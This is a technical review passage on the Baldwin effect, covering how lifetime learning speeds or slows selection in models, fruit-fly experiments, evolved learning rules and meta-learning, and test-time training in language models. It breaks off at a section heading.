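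In Papaj's model, the time insects spend learning lowers their fitness, because their early responses count towards it. This keeps some selection going, but selection is still weaker than it would be without learning. Paenke and colleagues found that counting the learning period weakens the effect of learning on selection without reversing it, as long as all individuals' learning curves have the same shape. If innately better individuals also improve earlier in life, the difference in timing can itself speed selection.

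### Flat ground and multiple peaks

Where the fitness landscape is flat, the slope of log fitness is zero, so learning can't weaken it and can only create a slope. To apply their rule to Hinton and Nowlan's model, Paenke and colleagues gave every learnable switch an initial setting, which an organism that can't learn keeps for life. Without learning, an organism with any switch in the wrong position has a fitness of 1, however close it is to the good network. With learning, its expected fitness rises as the number of learnable switches falls, provided all its other connections are right. The gain from learning therefore grows as organisms get closer to the good network, so learning speeds selection in this model.

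Learning creates a fitness slope across most of the landscape but almost removes it at the last step to the top. Suppose an organism has only one learnable connection, and it is initially set wrong. Without learning, a gene that sets the connection correctly would raise the organism's fitness from 1 to 20. With learning, the same gene makes almost no difference.

Learning's effect on evolution can also change direction on a smooth slope. Paenke and colleagues simulated 100 individuals on an S-shaped fitness curve, starting at a genetic value of about −3. When learning moved everyone the same distance uphill, it slowed evolution throughout, even where the curve gets steeper. When learning moved better genotypes further, it sped up evolution at first. This effect should reverse, according to the rule, at a genetic value of 0.14, which the learning population reached in generation 184. The learning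 population's lead over the population without learning was largest in generation 159 and had hardly shrunk by generation 184.

The gain-function rule can't predict how long a population takes to cross a valley between two fitness peaks, because it describes only the average change and a crossing requires unlikely events. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (Saito, Ishihara and Kaneko, 2012) studies such crossings and notes that Ancel found slower evolution on landscapes with a single smooth peak. In its model, each individual's trait varies randomly around its genetic value, without learning. This variation averages fitness over nearby traits, which lowers peaks and makes valleys shallower. On the single peak of the worked example, random variation with a variance of 3 would also weaken selection to a quarter of its strength, and would halve fitness at the optimum.

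Saito and colleagues found that random variation always made populations move more quickly from one peak to the next along a row of equal fitness peaks, but lowered their average fitness. With too much variation, a population could no longer stay on any peak. A faster search may be useful if there is a higher peak to find, but the population's average fitness is lower until it finds one.

### Fruit flies that learn where to lay eggs

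Mery and Kawecki observed both outcomes in an experiment with fruit flies, published in 2004. The flies could lay eggs on pineapple or orange, and the experimenters bred only from eggs laid on one of the two. In some lines, the experimenters first added a bitter chemical to the other fruit for a while, so the flies could learn to avoid it. After 23 generations, Mery and Kawecki measured the flies' preferences without the chemical.

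| Fruit selected for | Preference at the start | After 23 generations without learning | After 23 generations with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

Learning sped up the evolution of a preference for pineapple in flies and slowed the evolution of a preference for orange. Paenke and colleagues suggest that learning gives the largest proportional benefit to flies with an intermediate preference for the right fruit. Flies that strongly prefer the wrong fruit rarely try the right one, and flies that already prefer the right one have little left to learn. Selection for pineapple began below that intermediate point, and selection for orange began above it.

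Paenke and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simulation with a gain function that peaks at a preference of 50 percent. They chose that shape to fit the experiment, so the simulation shows that the explanation is consistent but does not test it independently. The starting preference and the fruit also varied together, so something particular to pineapple or orange could be responsible.

### Too little learning and too much

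Keesing and Stork varied the amount of learning in a population of 200 neural networks. The networks had to recognise the letters A to E in images of 9 by 9 pixels. Fixed detectors responded to lines in four orientations at 49 positions, and trainable weights connected them to one output for each letter. For each position and letter, two bits of a network's 490-bit genome set which orientation's connection started three times as strong as the others. Each network was then trained on labelled letters, and its fitness was the number of letters it classified correctly afterwards. Offspring inherited the genes for the starting weights but not the trained weights.

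After 100 generations, Keesing and Stork measured how well the networks did at birth. Networks whose ancestors had practised 20 times did much better than networks from a population that never practised. Practice typically raised a network's score by only about 5 percent within its own lifetime, so most of the improvement came from the effect of practice on which genes survived. With 500 practice trials, every network classified all five letters perfectly, so all had the same fitness whatever their genes, and the genes didn't improve.

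The distribution of practice mattered as well. The genes improved faster when each network received a random number of trials between 0 and 40, averaging 20, than when each received exactly 20. A network with poor starting weights may catch up after 20 trials but fail if it gets only three, while a network with good starting weights does well either way. Varying the practice therefore exposes genetic differences that a fixed amount would hide. Keesing and Stork reported that the system with equal practice performed twice as well as evolution alone, and the one with varied practice four times as well.

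### Which parts become innate

Selection may act strongly on one part of a trait while learning hides differences in another. In *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity*, Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2020) simulated 1,000 organisms, each with a trait made up of ten elements. For each element, an organism had either a fixed allele, which guaranteed the element, or a plastic allele, which let the organism learn it with a set probability, usually 0.5. Learning did not itself reduce fitness, so the plastic allele was worse only when learning failed. If an element adds $b$ to fitness and learning succeeds with probability $p$, the fixed allele's average advantage is $(1-p)b$. Selection for the fixed allele therefore almost disappears as learning becomes reliable.

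Mutation kept reintroducing plastic alleles, so the population settled at a balance between mutation and selection. Fixed alleles became most common for elements that were hard to learn, contributed a lot to fitness, or were needed for other elements to be useful. Morgan and colleagues then made an element easier to learn when more of the previous generation had it, as with a skill that animals copy from each other. If learning became fully reliable once everyone had the element, fixed alleles stayed at around 10 percent, about the level that mutation alone would produce. In some runs where learning became easier only after an element was already common, fixed alleles spread at first and then declined.

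Morgan and colleagues also replaced the simulated learners with 2,400 people, in 40 successive groups of 60, so that differences in difficulty came from real human learning. Participants studied eight cartoon amoebas for 15 seconds and then sorted them into good and bad. Each participant had a simulated gene for each amoeba that could guarantee credit whatever they answered, and participants with higher scores passed on more of their genes. People were right 99 percent of the time when the rule used one feature, such as colour, and 85 percent when a similar rule had exceptions. Fixed alleles stayed near the level expected from mutation under the one-feature rule but became more common under the rule with exceptions, especially for the exceptions themselves.

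### Survival and complexity

The gain function compares populations that both survive. Lambert, Achaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Baldwin effect reloaded*, added the possibility of extinction, which was central to Baldwin's own argument. In their model, the environment changes and the existing genotype is no longer adapted to it. An individual with this genotype still develops the right phenotype with probability $p$, and a mutation can produce a genotype that always does. Slides by the same authors on a version of the model, *The Baldwin effect 2.0*, give adapted individuals a birth rate of 2, maladapted ones a birth rate of 0.5, and both a death rate of 1. Before crowding, an individual with the old genotype then leaves an average of

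$$0.5(1-p) + 2p = 0.5 + 1.5p$$

offspring, compared with 2 for the new genotype. The old genotype replaces itself only if $p$ is at least 1/3. Below this threshold, more plasticity delays extinction and leaves more time for the right mutation to appear. Above it, the population can persist without the mutation, and more plasticity has two opposite effects, according to *The Baldwin effect reloaded*. A larger population produces more mutants, but each mutant has a smaller advantage. At $p = 0.4$ the new genotype leaves 82 percent more offspring than the old one, at $p = 0.8$ only 18 percent more, and at $p = 1$ no more at all. Intermediate plasticity gives the new genotype the best chance of taking over.

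Learning can stay useful for much longer if there is always more to learn. *Facilitation of Evolution by Plasticity Scales with Phenotypic Complexity* (Burtsev, Anokhin and Bateson, 2024) simulates organisms that build up a series of functional systems, each useful only when all its elements are present. Fitness is the number of complete systems. An organism gets a fixed number of attempts to fill in missing elements, and each missing element halves the chance that an attempt succeeds. When a mutation makes a learned element innate, the organism can use its remaining attempts on the next system.

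In simulations by Burtsev and colleagues with 20 elements per system, populations without plasticity averaged 14.3 systems after 25,000 generations. Populations with plasticity averaged 45.1, and had reached 14.3 after only 2,458 generations. The advantage grew with complexity, and with 40 elements per system plasticity sped up evolution about fortyfold. Incomplete systems contribute nothing to fitness, so without learning, selection doesn't favor partial progress toward a new system. Learning can make that progress improve fitness. However, the most plastic population tested evolved fewer inherited systems than populations with less plasticity.

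### When to expect each outcome

The effect of learning on selection depends on how fitness varies between genotypes with and without learning. If fitness hardly varies without learning, and better genotypes learn more successfully, selection should speed up, and fitness may rise suddenly after a long plateau. If fitness already rises smoothly without learning, and learning brings good and bad genotypes to nearly the same result, behaviour should improve quickly while the genes change slowly. A population can move from the first situation to the second as it approaches the optimum, so learning that speeds up the early stages of evolution may delay the last ones. For neural networks, the corresponding question is whether in-context learning weakens the gradient that would otherwise store answers in the weights.

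## Chalmers's evolution of a learning rule

Hinton and Nowlan gave their organisms a way to learn, as did Keesing and Stork. In *The Evolution of Learning* (Chalmers, 1990), the learning procedure itself had to evolve. Chalmers started with neural networks that could not learn. Each genome encoded only a formula for changing a network's connections after each example, with no information about the connections it had at birth. Selection favoured formulas that left networks good at their tasks.

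### The genome and the tasks

Each network has a few inputs connected directly to one output, plus a bias input that is always on. When the network processes an example, four numbers are available at each connection: the input's activation $a$, the network's output $o$, the target $t$ (the correct output) and the connection's current weight $w$. The formula for the change in weight combines these four numbers and their six pairwise products:

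$$\Delta w = k_0(k_1 w + k_2 a + k_3 o + k_4 t + k_5 wa + k_6 wo + k_7 wt + k_8 ao + k_9 at + k_{10} ot)$$

The genome has 35 bits. Five set $k_0$, which scales the whole change and lies between −64 and 64. Each of the other ten coefficients takes three bits and can be 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4. All the connections in a network use the same formula.

Chalmers prepared 30 yes-or-no tasks with two to seven inputs. One was to detect whether the fifth input was on, and another was to recognise a single pattern. All were linearly separable, which means that a network without intermediate layers can solve them if it has the right weights. The program measured a formula's fitness as follows:

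1. At the start of an evolutionary run, it picked 20 of the 30 tasks at random.
2. For each task, it created a network with random weights between −1 and 1.
3. It went through the task's examples ten times and applied the formula after each example.
4. It tested the network on the same examples, subtracted the average error from 1 and multiplied by 100. The formula's fitness was the average over the 20 tasks.

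Guessing would achieve a fitness of 50 percent. The population consisted of 40 genomes, initially random, and a run usually lasted 1,000 generations. Fitter formulas were more likely to reproduce. Among the new genomes, 80 percent swapped a stretch of bits with a partner, and each bit had a 1 percent chance of flipping. The best genome always survived into the next generation.

### The delta rule

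Engineers already knew a good learning procedure for such networks, the delta rule, which changes each weight in proportion to the error times the input:

$$\Delta w = \eta\, a\,(t - o)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose a network has two inputs with weights 0.5 and −0.3, and a bias weight of −0.5. In one example, the first input is 1, the second is 0 and the target is 1. The weighted sum is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, which the output unit's S-shaped function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns into an output of 0.5, so the error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 4, the first weight and the bias weight each rise by $4 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 2$. The second weight stays the same because its input is 0. The weighted sum is now $2.5 + 1.5 = 4$, and the output for the same example is 0.98.

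Chalmers reported the best formula from each of ten runs that differed only in their random seeds:

| Best formula | Runs | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule, learning rate 4 | 1 | 98.0% |
| Delta rule, learning rate 1 | 1 | 89.6% |
| $8(a - 0.5)(t - o)$ | 1 | 98.3% |
| $4(a - 0.25)(t - o)$ | 1 | 97.6% |
| Other formulas | 6 | 79.2% to 94.3% |

The exact delta rule evolved in two of these ten runs and in perhaps 20 percent of all runs with similar settings. When multiplied out, the other eight formulas also contain the delta rule's two terms, a positive $at$ and a negative $ao$. Every run produced a working learning procedure, although the formulas differed.

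Chalmers acknowledged that he chose the coding to make the delta rule possible, but selection still had to find it. About 23,000 of the 34 billion possible genomes encode some version of the rule, so 40,000 random genomes, as many as a run evaluates, would include one less than 3 percent of the time. The networks also received the correct answer after every example. *Born to Learn* (Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, 2017), a review of evolved networks that learn, describes a 1993 experiment by Nolfi and Parisi in which networks without this help evolved to generate their own teaching signals.

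### How fitness rose

All the formulas in the first generation scored between 40 and 60 percent. Chalmers describes a rapid rise within a few generations, as selection acted on small differences in fitness. The best formulas averaged 92.3 percent at the end. This fitness landscape is much easier to search than Hinton and Nowlan's, because a formula that moves the weights roughly the right way already does better than guessing. Selection can therefore favor partial improvements from the beginning.

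The published curve does not show whether individual runs improved smoothly, because it plots the best fitness every 25 generations, averaged over the ten runs. If each run had jumped from 50 to 90 percent at a different time, the average would have climbed in ten steps of 4 points. A plateau in a single run would be just as hard to see.

### How many tasks it takes

A formula could score well because it is a general learning procedure or because it happens to suit the tasks it evolved on. To find out which, Chalmers tested the winning formulas on the ten tasks left out of each run. They averaged 91.9 percent, almost the same as their 92.3 percent on the tasks they evolved on.

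He then varied the number of tasks in the evolutionary environment from 1 to 20, with ten runs for each number he tried. Fitness on the tasks used during evolution stayed near 90 percent. With one task, fitness on new tasks averaged 53 percent, barely better than guessing. With up to nine tasks, it was above chance but well below fitness on the tasks used during evolution, and with about ten it was nearly as high.

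Every network starts with random weights, so the genome can't store the answer to the single task directly. The formula instead pushes the weights towards values that suit that task. Chalmers compares this to the development of an innate ability, which needs a predictable sequence of experiences but isn't general learning. Such a formula doesn't work in a varied environment, because weights that suit one task are wrong for the next.

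The average therefore changed gradually as tasks were added, and the paper reports no sharp threshold. Individual runs may still have split between general and specialised rules. If half the runs at some setting produced a general rule that scored 90 percent on new tasks and the other half produced a specialised rule that scored 53 percent, the average would be about 72 percent, although no rule had that score. Researchers also vary the number of training tasks for transformers, where the same question arises of whether a gradual average hides a split between runs.

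The number ten is specific to this set of tasks and this coding, but variety also helped in a related experiment. According to *Born to Learn*, Fontanari and Meir used Chalmers's approach in 1991 on networks with binary weights. Evolution again rediscovered a human-designed rule, and networks did better on new tasks if they had evolved on more tasks.

### When a fixed response beats a poor learner

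Chalmers's networks could not inherit ready-made behaviour. A network that never changed its random weights could only guess, so even a poor learning rule gave an advantage. Animals can inherit useful responses, so an animal that learns poorly has to compete with others that inherited them.

Researchers often study this competition in a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left and a right arm, with a reward in one of them. Suppose the reward is on the left in 80 percent of lifetimes and stays in place for all ten trials of a lifetime. An agent that always turns left finds it 8 times on average. A learner that first turns left, and then chooses the correct arm with probability $r$ on each of the other nine trials, finds it

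$$0.8 + 9r$$

times. A perfect learner averages 9.8, but one with an $r$ of 0.7 averages only 7.1. The learner has no advantage until $r$ exceeds 0.8, so selection would remove most of the imperfect learners from which a good one might have evolved. Evolutionary computing researchers call such a problem deceptive, because following fitness uphill leads away from the best solution.

Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues (2009), in *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn*, used a T-maze in which they could adjust how deceptive the problem was. They compared ordinary selection for fitness with novelty search, which favours individuals that behave differently from earlier ones, whether or not they get more reward. Novelty search did significantly better because it encouraged adaptive behaviour to emerge. In further experiments, Risi, Hughes and Stanley (2010), in *Evolving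 Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search*, found that novelty search discovered behaviours that could serve as stepping stones to learning and that the search for fitness missed.

Another obstacle, besides a fixed response, is that an agent may need to detect the reward, store where it was and use that information on the next trial, and any one of these abilities may be useless without the others. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2014), in *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors*, argued that learning, memory and communication require neural structure that brings no immediate benefit. They adapted the T-maze to require learning, memory and communication in turn. Selection for fitness often produced simple behaviours that used none of them, whereas novelty search often evolved the required ability.

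These results identify a barrier that selection for performance may not cross. They don't explain how evolution crossed it, since natural selection doesn't reward novelty for its own sake. Ordinary gradient descent also follows performance alone, and a network it trains can store fixed answers in its weights. In this respect, such training resembles the T-maze more closely than it resembles Chalmers's experiment.

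### Reflexes as a trap and a starting point

Learning can also evolve from parts of a fixed response. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (2019), Pontes, Mobley and colleagues evolved small computer programs from an ancestor that could only reproduce. The programs had to follow a trail of nutrients. Numbers along the trail signalled left and right turns, but the experimenters chose new numbers for every lifetime, so a program could not inherit their meaning.

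The team ran 50 populations in each of four environments. In three of them, the beginning of the trail was predictable. For instance, the first turn was always to the right. Programs in 54 of these 150 populations evolved to finish the trail. In 42 of the 54, they used a reflex called error recovery. They turned in a default direction at any turn signal, and if that took them off the trail, they stepped back and went the other way. They learned what the signals meant in only 11 populations.

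Error recovery typically earned 78 to 84 percent of the maximum score, compared with 97 to 99 percent for learning. Pontes and colleagues concluded that learning was rare because lineages often found a reflex so good that learning brought no strong selective advantage, not because the computation was hard.

In the fourth environment, the first turns were unpredictable. No population there evolved learning or error recovery, and none got past the first turn. An environment that rewards only learning from the outset may therefore be too difficult for learning to evolve. In the other environments, programs first evolved to move, sense the trail and return to it after a mistake. Some of the learners still used error recovery at their first wrong turn, but they also stored the signal that had led to it and avoided repeating the mistake.

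Pontes and colleagues proposed that associative learning can arise suddenly through small changes to existing mechanisms, and reported results that supported this. If so, learning can appear abruptly with the final change even though its components took many generations to accumulate. Chance also matters a great deal. When the team swapped the left and right signals late in each trail, to favour programs that could relearn them, only 18 of 900 populations evolved any ability to relearn.

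### Networks that learn unseen tasks

Chalmers's networks needed to learn only a fixed mapping from inputs to an output. Miconi (2021), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, evolved networks for tasks that also required memory. In each trial, a network of 70 neurons received two signals in succession, each a 0 or a 1, and had to answer 0 or 1. Each task assigns one of the two answers to each of the four possible pairs of signals, so there are $2^4 = 16$ tasks.

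Miconi held back the task of deciding whether the two signals were the same. A network with no intermediate layer, such as Chalmers's, can't solve this task even with both signals present at once. Miconi also excluded the same task with every answer reversed, so that a network could not evolve to solve that one and then flip its answers. This left 14 tasks for evolution.

The experiment had three nested loops. Within a trial, the network had to keep the first signal in its activations until the second arrived. Over a lifetime of 400 trials on one task, feedback after each answer changed its connections. Across generations, evolution set two numbers for every connection, an innate weight $W$ and a degree of plasticity $\Pi$. The connection's total strength at time $t$ was

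$$W + \Pi\,P(t)$$

where $P(t)$ started at zero in each lifetime and changed with experience. For changing $P$, Miconi chose an existing learning rule, which stayed the same throughout evolution. Evolution could therefore decide how strongly the rule affected each connection, and what network it acted on, but not invent the rule as in Chalmers's experiment.

At the start of evolution, the networks barely improved at the withheld task over a lifetime, but after 1,000 generations they could learn it from feedback alone. Miconi repeated the experiment with six random seeds and also tried withholding three other tasks, which were much easier to learn. The networks had never seen the withheld tasks during evolution, but those tasks came from the same family of 16 as the others, so this is evidence of generalisation within a narrow range.

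When Miconi switched plasticity off, the networks learned neither the training tasks nor a withheld one. They still received feedback, so in principle they could have learned the task through their activations, as a transformer does when it learns in context. He attributed the failure partly to the small size of the networks. The failure shows that evolution did not find such a solution here, but not that activations are unsuited to learning.

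Miconi used a form of evolution that is close to gradient descent. In each generation, the program made 1,000 mutated copies of a single network and measured their errors. It then added up the mutations, weighted by these errors, to estimate the slope of the error. A standard gradient-descent optimiser used this estimate to adjust the original network, so the program did not choose parents from among the copies. Calculating the slope directly would have meant tracing each weight's effects through 20,000 time steps per lifetime, which Miconi considered infeasible.

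## Evolved starting weights compared with gradient-based meta-learning

Miconi could only estimate the slope of the error, but a program can calculate it directly if a lifetime consists of just a few learning steps. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, did this with MAML, an algorithm that searches for starting weights from which a network learns new tasks quickly. Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, tried to get the same result with mutation and selection. In both cases the inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, so the outer loop only has to improve a system that can already learn.

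### The two algorithms

MAML starts with random weights $\theta$ and repeats four steps:

1. It draws a batch of tasks from a family of related tasks.
2. For each task $i$, it copies the starting weights and trains the copy on a few examples. With a single gradient step, the copy's weights become $\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$, where $L_i$ is the error on the task and $\alpha$ is the learning rate.
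3. It measures each copy's error on new examples of the same task.
4. It calculates how these errors would change if the starting weights were slightly different, adjusts $\theta$ to reduce them, and discards the copies.

The last step has to differentiate through the learning in step 2. Leaving aside the difference between the two sets of examples, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta'_i) = (I - \alpha H_i)\,\nabla L_i(\theta'_i)$$

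Here $\nabla L_i(\theta'_i)$ is the slope of the error at the learned weights, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $H_i$ contains the second derivatives of the error at the starting weights.

Suppose a network has one weight, $\theta$, and two tasks. The error on task A is $2\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and the error on task B is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 10)^2$, which is lowest at 10. With a learning rate of 0.2, one gradient step moves the weight 80 percent of the way to its best value for A, but only 20 percent of the way for B.

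| Starting weight | Total error before learning | Total error after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 20.8 |
| 8 | 130 | 6.4 |

Ordinary training on both tasks at once settles at 2, which has the lowest total error without further learning. MAML settles at 8. A network starting at 8 does much worse before training on either task, but its copies do much better after each trains on a task, because 8 is close to the solution of the task that is slow to learn.

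Finn and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation because it leaves out the second derivatives. In this example it would settle at 5, with an error of 10 after learning. In practice the difference can be small. When networks had to distinguish five unfamiliar kinds of picture after seeing one example of each, those trained with the full version were right 48.7 percent of the time, and those trained with the simpler version 48.1 percent.

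The Baldwinian algorithm of Fernando and colleagues replaces the calculated slope with selection:

1. The program creates a population. Each genome contains starting weights and hyperparameters, which are settings of the learning procedure such as the learning rate.
2. Each individual receives a batch of tasks. It begins every task with its inherited weights and takes a fixed number of gradient steps.
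3. The program scores the individual on each task after learning and adds up the scores.
4. Fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce. Their offspring inherit the starting weights and hyperparameters, with random mutations, and the program discards whatever the parents learned.

In the example, a parent at 2 might have offspring at 1.5 and 2.5. After learning, their total errors are 23.3 and 18.5, so selection favours the one that started at 2.5. Its offspring then start near 2.5, not near 0.5 or 4, the values it reached by learning.

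Selection uses only the final scores, so it can improve settings that have no gradient, such as a choice between discrete actions, and lifetimes can include any number of learning steps. MAML has to backpropagate through every learning step, which becomes impractical when there are many.

### Fitting waves

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on tasks that each involved learning one sine wave from a few points. The waves differed in amplitude (0.1 to 5) and phase. Fernando and colleagues used the same task and the same small network. In each generation, they drew 25 waves, trained the networks on ten points from each wave for five gradient steps, and then tested them on ten other points.

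The experiments used two kinds of evolution. One was a genetic algorithm with a population of 100 networks. The other kept an average and a spread for every weight, sampled 25 networks from these, and moved the averages towards the fitter samples. Both achieved errors comparable to MAML's. Evolution used as much data per generation as MAML did per update, but needed far more computation. In one generation, the genetic algorithm's 100 networks took 12,500 gradient steps in total on the 25 waves, whereas a single network would have taken 125.

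After 20,000 generations, the average evolved network already produced a sine wave before it had seen any points. This is weak evidence that it had evolved to learn, because a network that can't learn also does best by producing a sine wave. Its best output is the average of all the waves, which is a wave with a height of about 1.6 and a mean squared error of about 3. Ordinary training on all the waves at once pushes a network towards the same curve, and Finn and colleagues found that a network trained this way adapted badly to a handful of points.

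The better evidence is that the evolved networks fitted new waves faster than the ordinarily trained network, much as MAML's networks did. Two networks can produce the same curve before learning and still respond differently to a gradient step, because the response depends on the weights that produce the curve. When Finn and colleagues gave a MAML-trained network points from only one half of the range, it could also fit the other half.

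### A cheetah with changing goals

Fernando and colleagues then evolved networks to control a simulated cheetah, which learned from rewards by trial and error. Each lifetime had ten episodes of 30 simulated seconds, and a network could adjust its weights 75 times per episode. Fitness was the total reward over all ten episodes, so slow learners paid for the time they took. The experiment compared three outer loops:

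- In Baldwinian evolution, each episode began with the inherited weights, and offspring inherited those weights too.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the network kept its learned weights from one episode to the next, and offspring inherited the final ones.
- In Darwinian evolution, there was no learning within a lifetime.

In one task, the cheetah had to run at a target speed that rose by 0.2 with each episode. Lamarckian evolution did best, followed by Baldwinian and then Darwinian. Fernando and colleagues explain that the speed learned in one episode was a good starting point for the next.

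In the other task, the cheetah had to run backwards and forwards in alternate episodes. Baldwinian cheetahs learned to do both. Lamarckian cheetahs ran only backwards and did worse than even the Darwinian ones, which could not learn. These results come from two Baldwinian evolutionary runs, two Lamarckian and one Darwinian. Unlike the Baldwinian networks, the Lamarckian ones carried learned weights both between episodes and between generations, and either difference could have kept them from learning to run in both directions.

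In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) tested inheritance between generations more thoroughly, with 20 runs for each setting. They evolved the bodies of soft robots, which learned to move during their lives. On rough ground that changed from one generation to the next, robots did better if they inherited what their parents had learned (Lamarckian inheritance), however much the ground changed. On flat ground where the required direction switched every generation, they did better without it. Lamarckian inheritance was better again when the robots had a sensor that indicated the direction, which let one set of weights produce both behaviours.

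Fernando and colleagues concluded that Baldwinian evolution is better when the tasks are broad or change quickly. The robot experiments suggest a narrower rule, that inheriting learned weights is harmful when successive tasks demand conflicting behaviour and nothing in the input indicates which behaviour is right.

Lamarckian evolution can also get stuck when the task never changes. Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, analysed a problem in which a string of bits has to be filled with 1s, block by block. Each additional 1 in a block lowers fitness until the block is complete. Suppose a block of four reads 0000, and learning consists of changing one bit at a time for as long as fitness improves. If a mutation produces 0011 in a Lamarckian lineage, learning turns it back into 0000 and the offspring inherit that. In a Baldwinian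 lineage, learning also turns 0011 into 0000, so the two have the same fitness, but 0011 remains in the genome. One more mutation can then produce 0111, from which learning completes the block.

For strings of $n$ bits in blocks of $k$, Benito and colleagues proved that the expected number of generations grows as $n^2$ with Baldwinian evolution, $n^k$ with Lamarckian evolution and $n^{k+1}$ without learning. Mayley's hiding effect helps here because it lets genes drift across a fitness valley that selection would otherwise keep them out of. But if each neighbouring string checked during learning counts as a separate trial, Baldwinian evolution is the slowest of the three for blocks of two bits and has an advantage only for longer blocks.

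### Biases became innate, but behaviour did not

The Baldwinian networks kept learning when the cheetah had to run both ways. Their learning rate rose to between 0.005 and 0.01. In the Lamarckian runs it fell to 0.00001, so those networks had almost stopped learning. Evolution also reduced the weight given to distant rewards in the Baldwinian runs and increased it in the Lamarckian runs.

Fernando and colleagues conclude that evolution made the learner's biases innate. No fixed behaviour could replace learning, because none suits all the tasks. A simulated cheetah that always runs backwards fails in half of its episodes, and a network that always produces the same wave is wrong for nearly all the other waves. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, by contrast, the best network never changed, so genes could in principle specify all of it.

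The wave experiment fits Maynard Smith's expectation about fixed environments. The waves' general shape was constant and became innate, but their height and position varied, so the networks had to learn those each time. By the same reasoning, a network trained on varied tasks should keep learning from its prompt but store in its weights whatever the tasks have in common.

Learning can also persist when the task never varies. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, evolved networks on a single fixed task, associating plants and animals with their attributes. Evolution without learning could solve it, so a fully innate solution was possible. But when they let every network learn by gradient descent before measuring its fitness, and passed on only the starting weights, the networks became much faster learners over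 4,000 generations while their error before learning stayed flat or rose. Mayley's hiding effect is a likely explanation for the lack of improvement before learning, since the networks could learn the answers easily.

### Gradual or sudden improvement

Fernando and colleagues plotted fitness over evolution but did not analyse whether it rose gradually or in jumps. Their curves for the cheetah task, which involves running both forwards and backwards, show the fitness of the best individual in each evolutionary run. Such a curve can rise abruptly when one much fitter mutant appears, even if most of the population has hardly changed.

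Midler and Pan Vazquez took networks from their experiment every 250 generations and counted how many passes through the data each one needed to reach a set standard. The number fell steadily, from 1,597 without evolution to 148 after 4,000 generations, although the networks' performance before learning didn't improve. Measurements so far apart could hide short jumps, but the pattern doesn't resemble the long standstill and sudden takeover in Hinton and Nowlan's model.

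Gradual improvement is plausible in these experiments because gradient descent already works in the first generation. Slightly better starting weights usually lead to slightly better results after learning, so selection can favor them from the start. A transformer, by contrast, cannot yet learn in context when its training begins.

### Physics networks

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Wong, Ooi and colleagues (2026) applied Baldwinian evolution to networks that solve equations from physics. Evolution shaped the distributions from which the hidden-layer weights were drawn. Each network then learned its output layer from scratch for every new problem, and its offspring did not inherit that layer. On an equation describing how substances spread and react, the evolved networks were 70 times as accurate as a gradient-based meta-learning method and needed about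 1/700 of the computing time.

The methods used different training data, so this isn't a fair comparison of selection and gradient descent. Learning only the output layer is also much easier than adjusting a whole network. Wong and colleagues fixed in advance which layers would evolve and which would learn, so evolution could not make the learned layers innate. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), which uses a similar division, points out that prescribing such a split does not by itself demonstrate a Baldwin effect.

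### Language models that keep training as they read

Some recent language models use gradient descent in both loops. In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights while it reads a text, by predicting each next token and correcting its errors. It then continues with the updated weights. Unlike in-context learning, this changes the weights, but the question of how to prepare a network to learn applies to both.

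Ordinary training optimizes weights to predict well without further changes. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) instead trained the starting weights to give low error after test-time updates, differentiating through those updates as MAML does. They first tested this on a small transformer without attention, which could retain information about earlier tokens only by changing its weights. Test-time training helped only slightly with ordinary starting weights, but with meta-learned ones the model did almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

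In a larger experiment, Tandon and colleagues used models with 3 billion weights and texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Their model combined test-time training with attention to the most recent 8,000 tokens. It predicted text slightly better than a model with full attention and processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast, but it was much worse at recalling exact details. It found a key hidden in 128,000 tokens 6 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for full attention. Weight updates compress a text and can lose details that full attention can still retrieve from the original tokens.

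Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, used a similar method to combine several attempts at a problem. They added a small set of trainable weights to a language model and left the rest unchanged. In the inner loop, these weights train on eight attempted solutions from other models. The model then solves the problem without the attempts in its prompt, and the outer loop improves the starting values of the added weights.

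Wu and colleagues tested a model with 4 billion weights on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. After training on eight attempts that were all wrong, it solved 69.5 percent of the problems. The best method that put the attempts in the prompt solved 32.9 percent. But the original model solved 71.7 percent when it reasoned at length without being given any attempts, so it is unclear how much the wrong attempts contributed.

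A network that can both update its weights and read its prompt has two ways to use the same information. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) describes a language model whose starting weights are meta-learned so that a gradient step on a document stores the document's facts. During this training, the prompt contains the question but not the document. If the document were included, the model could answer by reading it, and the outer loop would do less to make the weight updates useful.

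## Networks that learn whether to learn

Unlike MAML, memory-based meta-learning starts without a working inner loop, so the outer loop has to build one. Gradient descent trains a network with memory, which can then learn new tasks through changes in its activity while its weights stay fixed, much as a language model learns from its prompt. Training can also produce a network that gives one fixed response and doesn't learn. Lange and Sprekeler (2022), in *Learning Not to Learn*, calculated when each outcome is better and tested which one gradient descent produces.

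### Learning through activity

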